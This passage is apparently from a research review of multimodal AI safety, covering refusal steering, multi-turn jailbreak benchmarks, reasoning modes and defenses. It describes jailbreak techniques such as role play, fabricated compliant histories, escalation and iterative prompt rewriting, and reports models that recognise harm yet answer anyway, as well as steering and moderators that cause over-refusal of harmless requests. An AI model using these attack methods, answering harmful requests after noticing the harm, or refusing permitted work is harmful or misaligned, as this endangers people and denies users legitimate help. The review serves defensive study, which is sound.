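The three image-tool rows show smaller effects. Without any intervention, the image-tool ASR was 19.8%, 21.0% or 24.8% depending on the batch, and it varied by 7.4 points across the five repeat runs. The changes of +6.9 and +5.4 points are smaller than that range, and −7.9 is barely larger. Tian and colleagues ran a baseline in the same batch as each test to guard against this drift, so the comparisons are more reliable than the range suggests. Still, each change comes from few runs. On 202 questions, the interval for the 6.9-point rise is roughly −2 to 16, and for the 5.4-point rise roughly −3 to 14.

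Tian and colleagues take the similar effect sizes of adding and subtracting $u_{\text{direct}}$, 7.9 and 6.9 points, as support for a shared safety axis within the image-tool pipeline. With this much noise, the similarity could easily be luck. The effect of adding $u_{\text{direct}}$ was also U-shaped, with the ASR rising again beyond a certain strength.

Subtracting a direction associated with refusal should make a model less safe in almost any pipeline, so even a large and certain effect in these rows would not show how a tool call works. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing such a direction suppressed language models' refusals of harmful requests, with no tool call involved. Tian and colleagues did not subtract a direction when the model responded directly, so we don't know from their results whether the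 effect is larger after a tool call.

### Testing the shift itself

A more direct experiment is to take the average shift that one pipeline causes, add it to a model in a different pipeline, and see whether that model then behaves as it would in the first. Tian and colleagues define such a shift but say they do not add it to a model. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment for the blank image, also on Qwen3-VL-8B.

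A blank image changes the model's hidden state at layer 18, at the last token of the input. Adding the average change to 100 harmless requests that had no image raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from requests with the blank image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A random direction of the same size changed refusals by only −5 and −2. The shift at this single position therefore accounts for about half of the image's effect.

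Tian and colleagues report no control with random directions, which is important because any disturbance to the hidden states might change some borderline answers. The vector $u_{\text{tool}}$ had little effect in direct response, which suggests that not every vector lowers the ASR, but a set of random vectors at the same strength would be a much better test.

Suresh and colleagues used stronger controls on a related problem. They tried to make three vision-language models decline more of the questions that a picture cannot answer, such as what a person in a photograph is thinking. They built their direction from questions that each model naturally declined or answered, and tested it on 900 questions about images that they had not used to build or tune it. Refusals rose by 1.1 to 15.1 points in all 21 combinations of model and instructions, and 20 of the intervals excluded zero. In the two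 conditions with controls, refusals were 4.9 to 11.9 points higher than with a random direction or one built from shuffled labels.

They also asked the steered models to describe each picture, and none of the three models refused any of the 704 requests. This is reassuring, though "Explain what is in the image" is very easy to recognize as harmless. The study is good evidence that a single direction can influence when a vision-language model declines to answer, but weaker evidence about harmful requests, which it did not test.

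### More refusals of everything

Tian and colleagues measured the interventions only on harmful questions, so they did not test for a well-known side effect. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests too. If $u_{\text{direct}}$ does the same in Qwen3-VL-8B, the drop from 36.6% to 23.8% partly reflects a general reluctance to answer.

Steering can make a model refuse questions it should answer. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to steer vision-language models to answer questions on permitted subjects and decline the rest. Their first version raised refusals from 0% to 95% on the forbidden subjects, but also from 0% to 97% on the permitted ones. They then trained a gate that leaves the hidden states nearly unchanged for permitted questions. Refusals of those questions fell to 0.5%, while refusals on the forbidden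 subjects stayed at 95%.

To separate caution from good judgment, Zhang and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, and let $z$ convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

The separation $d'$ measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and the criterion $c$ is lower when the model refuses more of both. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often (its criterion fell by 0.52) but became worse at telling the two kinds of request apart (its separation fell from 1.86 to about 1.4).

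A shift that adds the same amount to every safety score, including those of harmless requests, would have much the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal. Calculating both measures after the tool task would show whether the shift does this or makes the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Images that weaken refusal and images that trigger it

Earlier work on hidden states found that images make models less safe. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared requests that included an image with the same requests with a caption in its place, using two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Using the hidden states, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy for the text versions, but only about 65% for the image versions. The text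 classifier labeled about 70% of the harmful requests with images as safe.

The two studies describe opposite effects in nearly the same words because they define "safe" differently. Zou and colleagues build their direction by subtracting the average state for harmful *requests* from the average for harmless ones. Moving towards their "safe" side means that the model represents the request as more harmless, so it is more likely to comply and the ASR rises. Tian and colleagues sort by *answers*, so moving towards their "safe" side should lower the ASR.

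Zou and colleagues then removed the part of each image's shift that lay along their direction. On MM-SafetyBench questions with rendered text, LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR fell from 69.3% to 39.7%. This suggests that the shift at least partly caused the unsafe answers.

In newer models, an image can instead push hidden states towards refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, took refusal directions from text-only examples and applied them to images. In Gemma-3-4B, the hidden states for both harmless and harmful images lay far towards refusal. Yet when asked to caption such images, the model refused only 0.1% of the harmless ones and 18.2% of the harmful ones. The mere presence of an image can therefore move a state far along a refusal direction without making the model refuse.

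Safety scores are hard to compare between pipelines because the tool task adds pictures to the context, and these may change the score without making the model any more likely to refuse. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average hidden state for randomly colored images, which carry no meaning. With this correction, steering raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals from 14.2% to 78.5% on harmful images and from 0.1% to 2.2% on harmless ones. Some models needed the correction. Without it, steering made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of harmless images, compared with 7.3% when it was applied. The method also lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on a general test of image understanding from 50.8% to 38.2%.

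Researchers disagree about how much images affect refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. Zhang and colleagues say this is wrong, but the two groups' results on Qwen3-VL-8B are nearly identical for openly harmful requests. Adding a blank image raised refusals from 97.0% to 98.5% in one study and from 96.9% to 98.5% in the other. Zhang and colleagues found the large change on harmless requests that sound risky, which Li and colleagues did not include. The image seems to matter most when the text alone doesn't settle whether the model will refuse.

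Li and colleagues also found that capturing how models represent harm takes about five directions for text and at least 50 for images. MM-SafetyBench moves the key phrase of each question into the image, so a single direction may miss much of what makes these questions harmful. Tian and colleagues' direction could still work well if it mainly reflects the model's readiness to refuse, whatever the reason.

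The largest gap in the evidence is that Tian and colleagues examined the inside of only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in which a refusal direction may be unusually easy to find. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three models to decline harmless visual questions when unsure, then compared the hidden states for answered and declined questions. The two groups separated clearly along a refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-8B, moderately in LLaVA-1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision. Models that reason before answering may differ too, since *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal.

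Even closely related models can behave differently. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a blank image made the standard edition of Qwen3-VL-8B stricter but the reasoning edition of the same size less strict. The reasoning edition's refusals of harmless requests fell from 50.8% to 27.8%, and its refusals of harmful ones fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. Gemma-3-12B, which had the largest fall in ASR after the tool task, is an open model, so researchers could run the same tests on it.

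## Conversations that lead up to a harmful question

In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the earlier turns were not written to lead up to the harmful question, and text alone made little difference. But someone who wants harmful help may build up to it gradually, starting with a general question about a picture, then asking for detail, then making the real request. *SafeMT* (October 2025, ACL 2026) tests conversations of this kind. GPT-4o's ASR was 15.4% for a single question and 50.8% at the end of an eight-turn conversation.

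### Eight thousand scripted conversations

*SafeMT* starts from 2,000 harmful questions with pictures, some from existing test sets such as MM-SafetyBench and some new. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the conversations. Each question has versions of two, four, six and eight turns, all with the same picture. The last turn is the question the tested model has to answer, so a two-turn conversation has only one earlier turn.

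The scripts use four persuasion techniques. In role play, the user adopts a persona, such as a novelist doing research. In-context learning inserts earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered harmful questions. Image reference replaces a sensitive word with a pointer to the picture. Topic change starts with harmless subjects and introduces the harmful one late.

The table gives the ASR, in percent, for seven of the 17 models.

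| Model | Single question | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 35.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.7 | 44.3 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.5 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 10.7 | 19.1 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 42.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 12.7 | 22.1 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 43.4 |
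| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4 | 42.4 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

All 17 models had a higher ASR at eight turns than on a single question. Most of GPT-4o's rise came early, with 20 points from the first prior turn and only 4 between four turns and eight. Llama-3.2-90B's ASR rose more steadily, gaining 12 points between four turns and eight.

### Length or content

One explanation in *SafeMT* is that models "forget" their safety rules as a conversation goes on. The early jump in most models doesn't fit this well, since a model has had little time to forget anything after one exchange.

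Both experiments tested Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, which helps to separate the effect of length from that of content. In *SafeMT*, adding one prior turn written to lead up to the question raised the ASR by about 27 points in both models. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, adding an unrelated text exchange changed it by about one point in each. The two studies used different questions and judges, but a gap this large suggests that the earlier turn's content matters far more than its presence.

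The conversations also differ from the single questions in more than length. The scripts usually reword the final question to fit the earlier turns, so this is not a matched comparison. One published example, filed under malware, ends with a question about how to trace a cyberattack to its source, which is routine work for defenders.

Other models wrote the assistant's side of each script, and the team edited out refusals to keep the conversations risky. The tested model is therefore given a history of cooperative replies that it might not have written itself, whereas in a live conversation it could have refused at the second turn. A developer who calls a model directly can supply an invented history like this, but someone typing into a chat app usually can't. The results are best read as a test of whether a model will continue a risky conversation in which the assistant has already cooperated.

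The way the team chose the questions may also partly explain the low single-question rates. The team kept some questions because three open models had "successfully intercepted" them, which seems to mean the models refused. If so, those questions were already known to fail when asked directly, and almost any rewording could raise the rate. Two of the three models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are also among the 17 in the results.

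The technique affects the ASR even when the conversation length is fixed. In four-turn conversations, Qwen2-VL-72B had an ASR of 39.2% with role play, 34.6% with image reference and 20.8% when the picture was random noise. Its ASR on single questions was 15.0%. The team doesn't say whether the three groups of conversations used the same questions, so some of the difference may come from the topics. LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, had a higher ASR on single questions (58.0%) than in the conversations (between 44% and 54%).

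Missing disclaimers may explain part of the rise too, since *SafeMT*, like MM-SafetyBench, counts legal, financial and health advice as unsafe if it lacks a disclaimer. Every model had an ASR above 65% on financial advice.

To isolate the effect of conversation length, researchers would need to add neutral exchanges at the start and keep the final question and the turn before it fixed. The topic-change technique comes closest to this, but the team does not list its ASR alongside the other techniques. The effect may well differ between models, since extra length made one model refuse more and another refuse less in Hadeliya and colleagues' text-only padding experiment.

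*MultiBreak* (2026), a text-only benchmark, uses a fairer baseline because it compares multi-turn attacks with single-turn attack prompts for the same harmful goals, rather than with plain questions. The gap in ASR still widened with the number of turns, and six-turn conversations raised the ASR by up to 44.8% in the categories where single prompts worked worst. However, *MultiBreak* groups its conversations by how many turns a successful attack needed, so the six-turn group consists of attacks that had already worked at six turns. This favors the longer conversations.

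### The Safety Index

To summarize a model's results in one number, the *SafeMT* team proposes a Safety Index, where higher is safer. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\text{SI} = \left(1 - \sum_{k} w_k\,\text{ASR}_k\right)\left(1 - \bar{\sigma}\right), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-k}}{\sum_m e^{-m}}$$

The first factor is based on a weighted average of the ASRs at $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns. The weights shrink quickly as $k$ grows, so attacks that succeed early count more against a model. The second factor penalizes inconsistency. For each question, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the labels (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) starting at the first length where the attack worked, and $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average of $\sigma$ over questions.

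The weights come to 70.2%, 25.8%, 3.5%, 0.5% and 0.06%, so single questions and two-turn conversations carry 96% of the total. For GPT-4o, the weighted ASR is

$$0.702(0.154) + 0.258(0.358) + 0.035(0.468) + 0.005(0.493) + 0.0006(0.508) \approx 0.219$$

The first factor is therefore 0.781. The published index is 0.6223, so the second factor is about 0.80. Although the index is meant for conversations, failures in long ones barely affect it. If GPT-4o had failed on every eight-turn conversation instead of half of them, the first factor would have fallen by only 0.0003.

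The printed formula is ambiguous because its sums run from 0 to $n$, but the text defines $n$ as the set {1, 2, 4, 6, 8} and calls $k$ the "round number". If $k$ were instead each length's position in the list, from 1 to 5, the first two lengths would get 87% of the weight. $\sigma$ is also undefined for a question on which no attack succeeds.

A larger problem is that the second factor can give a better index to a model that fails more often. Suppose one model safely answers every question asked on its own but fails in every conversation. Its labels never vary after the first failure, so $\bar{\sigma}$ is 0 and its index is 0.70. A second model fails only in the two-turn conversations. Its labels are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43, so its index is 0.42.

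In the published results, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a lower ASR than Qwen2-VL-7B at four of the five lengths, but their indices are nearly equal (0.6045 and 0.6011). The separate ASRs for each length are more informative than the index.

### Taking the pictures out

The scripts in *SafeMT* are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to attack GPT-4o and another copy of itself. The attacker read each reply before writing its next message, and could attach pictures from the web or from an image generator. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. A search procedure tried many possible continuations and explored the promising ones further. The researchers started with 348 harmful goals and obtained 756 unsafe conversations.

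To see what the pictures contributed, Huang and colleagues took every turn that had one, sent the same text without it, and scored the new reply. The number of turns scoring 4 or 5 fell 37%, from 652 to 411, and the average score fell by 0.375. They conclude that pictures make a request more specific and turn general guidance into something more usable.

That is plausible, but the test probably overstates the effect. The attacker often replaced sensitive words with references to the picture, so deleting the picture could leave a question that nobody could answer. The researchers had also kept these conversations because the attack had worked, so some of the high scores would probably have fallen if the model had answered again with the picture still in place. They don't report this control, which would have been easy to run.

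Replacing a picture with a written description is a better test because it keeps more of the information. *SafeMT* did this with single questions from MM-SafetyBench, and every model except Llama-3.2-90B gave safe answers more often with the description. In multi-turn conversations, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *MTMCS-Bench* that Llama-3.2-90B and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely with the actual picture. Pictures don't seem to have a consistent effect on safety, either in conversations or in single requests.

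Huang and colleagues also tracked the harm score by turn. It rose until about turn six and then fluctuated. GPT-4o scored all the replies up to each turn together, so the score could rise even if no later reply was more harmful than an earlier one. The fluctuation is also hard to interpret, because the search stopped once an attack succeeded. The scores for later turns therefore come only from the few conversations in which the attack had not yet succeeded.

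### Many attempts without a conversation

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran about 11,700 tests on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 200 harmful goals and measured two success rates. The strict rate counts only full compliance, while the lenient rate also counts partial compliance, meaning an incomplete answer that someone could still use. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and GPT-5.2 judged the replies.

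Each attack had up to ten turns. Crescendo starts harmlessly and escalates, trying a new approach when the target refuses. Violent Durian applies pressure from the start, for example by claiming authority or urgency. PAIR rewrites a single message after each failure and sends it in a fresh conversation that contains none of the earlier attempts. The table gives the results in percent across all six models, with text-only messages.

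| Attack | Target sees earlier turns | Strict ASR | Lenient ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, one attempt | No | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Violent Durian | Yes | 27.5 | 36.2 |
| Crescendo | Yes | 28.5 | 72.6 |
| PAIR | No | 74.8 | 92.9 |

In the most successful attack, the target received each request without any earlier conversation. An attacker who can rewrite a request ten times and learn from each failure doesn't need a long context to get a harmful answer, so it is risky to attribute a high "multi-turn" ASR to the conversation itself.

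The direct request also had only one attempt. If ten attempts each had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 27% of the time, close to the strict rate for Crescendo. Repeating the request would probably succeed less often, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. A fair baseline would still give the direct request ten attempts too.

Newer models were more resistant to some attacks but not to all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a strict ASR of 2% on direct requests, 0% with Violent Durian, 13% with Crescendo and 46% with PAIR. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were 4.5%, 9%, 27% and 67%, in the same order. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so the rates may not hold for later models.

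The rates depend heavily on which model writes the attack. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker and kept the same targets, the strict rate for Crescendo on a balanced subset of 50 goals rose from 25% to 69%.

The measured success rates also depend on the judge. Crescendo's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from 13% to 49% under the lenient rule. In a sample with extra unsafe answers, human annotators agreed with only 58% of the judge's verdicts of full compliance. The annotators did not agree especially well with each other either, with a kappa of 0.56 on the strict boundary and 0.69 on the lenient one. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark that can hold the number of turns and retries fixed, also found that measured success changes substantially with the judge.

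Since the judge was given one reply at a time, it could miss a harmful plan spread over several harmless-looking replies. Huang and colleagues avoided this by scoring the replies together, but the resulting score naturally builds up as replies are added.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether it helps an attacker to switch between text, pictures and, where the model accepts them, audio and video. The pictures were images of the attacker's text. Of 24 comparisons, none showed a clear gain for the attacker from switching, and six favored staying with text. The clearest effect was a drop of 12 points for GPT-4o under Violent Durian. The test provides little evidence about photographs or diagrams that add information of their own.

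### The same question with a different history

Liu, Kim and colleagues paired each unsafe conversation with a safe one to test both whether a model resists attacks and whether it can still help an honest user in a similar conversation. The attack rates above measure only the first. Their benchmark starts from 752 everyday scenes, each with three-turn conversations.

In the escalation design, the two versions of a conversation share their first two turns and differ only in the last. For example, a user asks about a photograph of hikers near a cliff, first what one person is doing and then how close the others are to the edge. The safe version ends with a question about safety equipment, and the unsafe version ends with a question whose answer would help someone cause a fall.

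The context-switch design reverses this. The first turn states either a harmful aim or an innocent one, and the next two questions are the same in both versions. The model should answer a question about how stable the rock looks if the user is planning a safe visit, but not if the user has just asked how to push someone. Unlike *SafeMT*, this design controls for length and wording by keeping these two questions identical, so only the earlier context determines how the model should respond.

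A judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each conversation from 1 to 5, for safety in the unsafe versions and for helpfulness in the safe ones. The safety score is also lower if a model refuses before any harmful aim is clear. The table shows five of the 15 models.

| Model | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
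| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model under escalation, but it was much less helpful than GPT-5.2 in harmless context-switch conversations. GPT-5.2 had the best helpfulness score in both designs and tied for the best safety score in the context-switch design.

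The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice questions about what the user wanted. Of the 15 models, 14 recognized harmful aims better when the user stated the aim at the start than when it emerged gradually. Qwen3-VL-32B recognized 85% of the aims stated at the start and 56% of those that emerged gradually. This agrees with a finding in *SafeMT* that most models are more likely to answer a harmful request near the end of a conversation than near the beginning.

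However, recognition did not always lead to safer replies, since a model can identify what a user wants when asked to and still answer the follow-up questions. Safety scores were higher in the context-switch design for only nine of the 15 models, and they fell for Llama-3.2-90B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

To check the judge, the researchers had people rate 50 replies. For GPT-4.1, the average human and judge scores differed by at most 0.04. This is encouraging, but similar averages don't show that the judge was right about each conversation. The judge, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models tested, so its own scores deserve some caution.

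### Moderators and what they cost

A dialogue moderator is a separate model that reads the whole conversation. *SafeMT* builds one by training Gemma-3-4B on 7,000 examples from its own dataset. The moderator predicts the harmful question behind a conversation and assigns it to a category such as fraud or health advice. The application then adds the predicted intent and the matching safety rule to the system prompt of the answering model, which still determines the response.

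The moderator clearly lowered the ASR of most open models tested and did better than LlavaGuard, an earlier moderator trained on single questions. It made little difference to two LLaVA-NeXT models until the team trained them to follow its rules, presumably because a rule helps only if the model follows it. The moderator helped most with legal, financial and health questions, where it prompted models to add missing disclaimers, so some of the improvement came from those disclaimers rather than from fewer dangerous answers.

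The team also acknowledges that the moderator led some models to refuse too readily, especially Llama-3.2-11B and Llama-3.2-90B. It could not measure the full extent of this, because the dataset contains no harmless conversations. Each question appears in conversations of four lengths, and the team doesn't say whether it kept all four together when it split the data into training and test sets. If it did not, the moderator was trained on versions of some test conversations.

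Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter moderator, called LLaVAShield, that labels the user's and the assistant's sides of a conversation separately. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 95.7% on the user's side and 92.2% on the assistant's. The next best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 75.5% and 77.9%. On the user's side, LLaVAShield caught 156 of 170 unsafe cases and raised no false alarms.

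The test may have been too easy because the original safe conversations came from a general collection of discussions about pictures, while the unsafe ones came from the automated attacker. A moderator could learn to tell these two sources apart without learning much about borderline requests.

LLaVAShield's results on VLGuard, an outside test with both safe and unsafe single requests, support this concern. It caught 98.7% of the unsafe requests, compared with 76.8% for GPT-5-mini. But its published accuracy, recall and precision imply that it wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe ones, compared with about 2% for GPT-5-mini.

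A simpler option is to add a defensive instruction to the prompt. Liu, Kim and colleagues tried several defenses on Qwen3-VL-8B, and an instruction called DPP worked best. It raised the safety score from 2.42 to 3.74 under escalation and from 2.87 to 4.05 after a context switch, while helpfulness stayed level in one design and rose slightly in the other. Immune, a more elaborate method that uses a second model to steer the first as it writes each answer, raised the context-switch safety score to 3.53 but reduced helpfulness from 3.65 to 2.77.

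With DPP, the model's recognition of harmful aims in the context-switch conversations fell from 76% to 54%. The instruction seems to have made the model answer more cautiously without helping it understand the user.

Developers can also train the answering model itself on multi-turn attacks. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models this way and tested them on the *SafeMT* conversations. The Safety Index rose from 0.4956 to 0.8122, but it mostly reflects single questions and two-turn conversations. The drop in ASR at every conversation length is more useful evidence. The helpfulness score also improved.

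## Reasoning and checking steps before the answer

In the experiments so far, the added text and pictures came before the harmful question. Many models also write out their reasoning between the question and the answer, and a developer can add a step there that checks the picture, the request or a draft answer. Unlike an unrelated earlier turn, this text can address the harmful request itself, which can lead the model to refuse or to justify answering.

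### Switching reasoning on and off

Qwen3, a family of language models from 2025, has a thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. Developers can turn this mode on or off without changing the weights, so doing so changes only the pipeline. Three tests gave conflicting results about how the mode affects safety. All three used text-only models, so they provide only indirect evidence about vision-language models.

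*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,128 harmful questions, balanced across six topics and three levels of severity. A judge model rated each final answer from 0 to 3 for harm, and separately for how feasible it would be to carry out. Thinking made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier. It made the middle-sized models safer, with less harmful answers and more refusals.

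Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* that thinking raised the rate of harmful answers in all three model sizes they tested. They used 2,000 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak test set. The intervals in the table treat the results with and without thinking as independent samples.

| Model | ASR, thinking off (%) | ASR, thinking on (%) | Rise in points (95% interval) |
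|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 | 41.4 | 6.0 (3 to 9) |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3 | 35.6 | 3.3 (0.4 to 6) |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9 | 41.5 | 10.6 (8 to 14) |

Size can't explain the disagreement, because these three models are in the middle of the Qwen3 range, where Gao and colleagues found that thinking helped. Size could still explain why the effect reverses within *SafeRBench*, but the evidence for a reversal at large sizes comes from one model. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to an "always-help" tendency in very capable models. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, however, they found that the largest model was the safest.

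The two studies may disagree partly because they judged answers differently. Mao and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe, while Gao and colleagues used a graded scale. Suppose that without thinking, 20 answers in 100 get a harm rating of 3 and the rest get 0, and that with thinking, 30 get a rating of 1 and the rest get 0. The average rating falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but the number of answers with some harm rises from 20 to 30, so both studies could be right about the same set of answers.

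The prompts seem the most likely explanation. WildJailbreak's prompts are written to get around a model's refusals, for example by giving a harmful request an innocent purpose, whereas Gao and colleagues don't describe disguising their questions. Reasoning may help a model recognize an openly harmful request but also give it more opportunity to accept a false purpose.

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) provides some support for this. Yang applied four automated attack methods to Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using harmful requests from two benchmarks. Thinking raised the ASR in 29 of 32 comparisons. For one attack, all four models have almost identical rates on the two benchmarks, which may be a copying error. Without the repeated figures, the count is 25 of 28. Both tests with adversarial prompts found that thinking made Qwen3-8B less safe. Nobody seems to have settled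 the question by giving the same models the same requests, both plain and disguised, with thinking on and off, and scoring all the responses with one judge.

### Noticing the harm and answering anyway

Mao and colleagues also divided the reasoning before each harmful answer into three stages: identifying a risk, analyzing it and choosing a response. In most of the unsafe cases, the model identified the harm and then overrode that assessment. This pattern, which they call self-jailbreak, accounted for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's failures.

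In Qwen3-32B, 59% of these cases were "warn but answer", where the model treated a disclaimer as enough. In another 37%, the model reinterpreted the user's aim as harmless, for instance by assuming the user was a student. The remaining 4% involved confused logic.

Gao and colleagues seem to draw a more hopeful conclusion, because the models that recognized harmful intent more often also gave much less harmful answers (a rank correlation of about −0.95 across 19 models). But they measured recognition by whether the model identified the user's intent before redirecting the request to something safe. The measure therefore partly reflects redirection, which doesn't happen when a model notices the harm and answers anyway.

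### Comparing modes and comparing models

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one gives weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than turning reasoning on in a single model, because two models usually have different training. Yang compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which always reasons, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which doesn't. Under one attack, the ASR was 39.0% for the reasoning model and 0.2% for the other. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B under the same attack raised the ASR only from 0.8% to 9.2%. The gap between the two Llama models could mostly reflect safety training that only one of them had.

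The closest evidence for vision-language models has the same weakness. *SafeMLRM* (2025) compared differently trained models, and so did part of the blank-picture experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In that part, the blank picture made the standard edition of Qwen3-VL-8B stricter and the reasoning edition less strict.

That contrast suggests that a picture can change how a reasoning model compares with an ordinary one, so the text-only results may not apply directly. It doesn't show that the written reasoning caused the difference, because the two editions have different weights. A cleaner test would give one vision-language model the same pictures and questions with thinking switched on and off.

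### ECSO and ETA

Two methods from 2024 add a check to the pipeline without retraining the answering model. ECSO, by Gou and colleagues, is based on the idea that the language model inside a vision-language model refuses harmful requests more reliably when they arrive as text. The model answers the question using the picture, then checks whether its own answer is unsafe. If it finds the answer unsafe, it describes the picture in words and answers again using only the description and the question.

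Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, introduced a method whose name stands for "evaluating then aligning". It uses two outside models as checkers. The first is CLIP, which turns pictures and text into vectors that can be compared. The picture's score is

$$s(x) = \max\big(0,\ \cos(C_I(x),\, C_T(p))\big)$$

where $C_I(x)$ is the vector for the picture $x$, and $C_T(p)$ is the vector for a text $p$ that lists kinds of unsafe content. A score of 0.16 or more counts as unsafe. The vision-language model then drafts an answer, and a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) scores the text. A score of 0.06 or less counts as unsafe.

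If only one of the two checks fails, the user receives the draft unchanged. If both fail, the model starts again with a fixed opening such as "As an AI assistant," and writes the new answer one sentence at a time. It produces five candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$S(x, O_i) = \frac{1}{i}\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(C_I(x),\, C_T(O_i))\big) + r(O_{\le i})$$

Here $O_i$ is the candidate for sentence $i$, and $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer up to that point. The first term favors sentences relevant to the picture. This term applies from the second sentence on and shrinks as the answer gets longer.

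Each part of the correction reduces unsafe answers, and using both reduces them further. On SPA-VL, a test of harmful questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 46.0% of the time. The fixed opening alone lowered this to 30.9%, the sentence search alone to 32.1%, and the two together to 17.0%. With only the fixed opening, the model often began by refusing, then wrote "However" and gave the harmful content.

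On MM-SafetyBench, ECSO lowered this model's ASR from 40.5% to 15.9%, and ETA lowered it to 15.8%. When Ding and colleagues added adversarial text to harmful requests from another test set, the ASR was 62.0% without a defense, 59.0% with ECSO and 22.6% with ETA. ECSO replaces the picture with words but leaves the adversarial text in place, which probably explains why it helped so little.

ETA added an average of 0.1 seconds per answer and ECSO added 0.39 seconds. Ding and colleagues say ECSO was slower because the model judged its own answers poorly, which led to many unnecessary corrections. They measured these times on ordinary benchmark questions, where ETA should rarely need to correct anything. The 0.1 seconds is therefore mostly time spent checking, and an answer that needs five candidates for every sentence would take longer.

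ETA changes a draft only when both checks fail, which protects harmless answers but can let harmful ones through. The CLIP check evaluates only the picture, so if a user attaches a holiday photograph to a harmful question, the picture will probably pass and ETA will leave the draft alone, however harmful it is. The MM-SafetyBench result may also somewhat overstate ETA's effectiveness, because Ding and colleagues used 100 pictures from that benchmark to show that their image score separated safe pictures from unsafe ones.

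ECSO's benefit did not carry over well to newer models. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. On a safety scale from −3 to 3, the average score over five benchmarks rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.58 to 1.59 for the 7-billion-parameter one. But the share of answers with the top safety score fell by two to three percentage points for both models.

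### Tools made of words

SaFeR-ToolKit trains the answering model to write its own safety checks, which Xu and colleagues call "virtual tools". Each tool is a named step that the model fills in with text, without running an outside program or getting an image back. The 60 standard tools are divided into perception (what is in the picture), reasoning (what the user wants and what could go wrong) and decision (how to respond).

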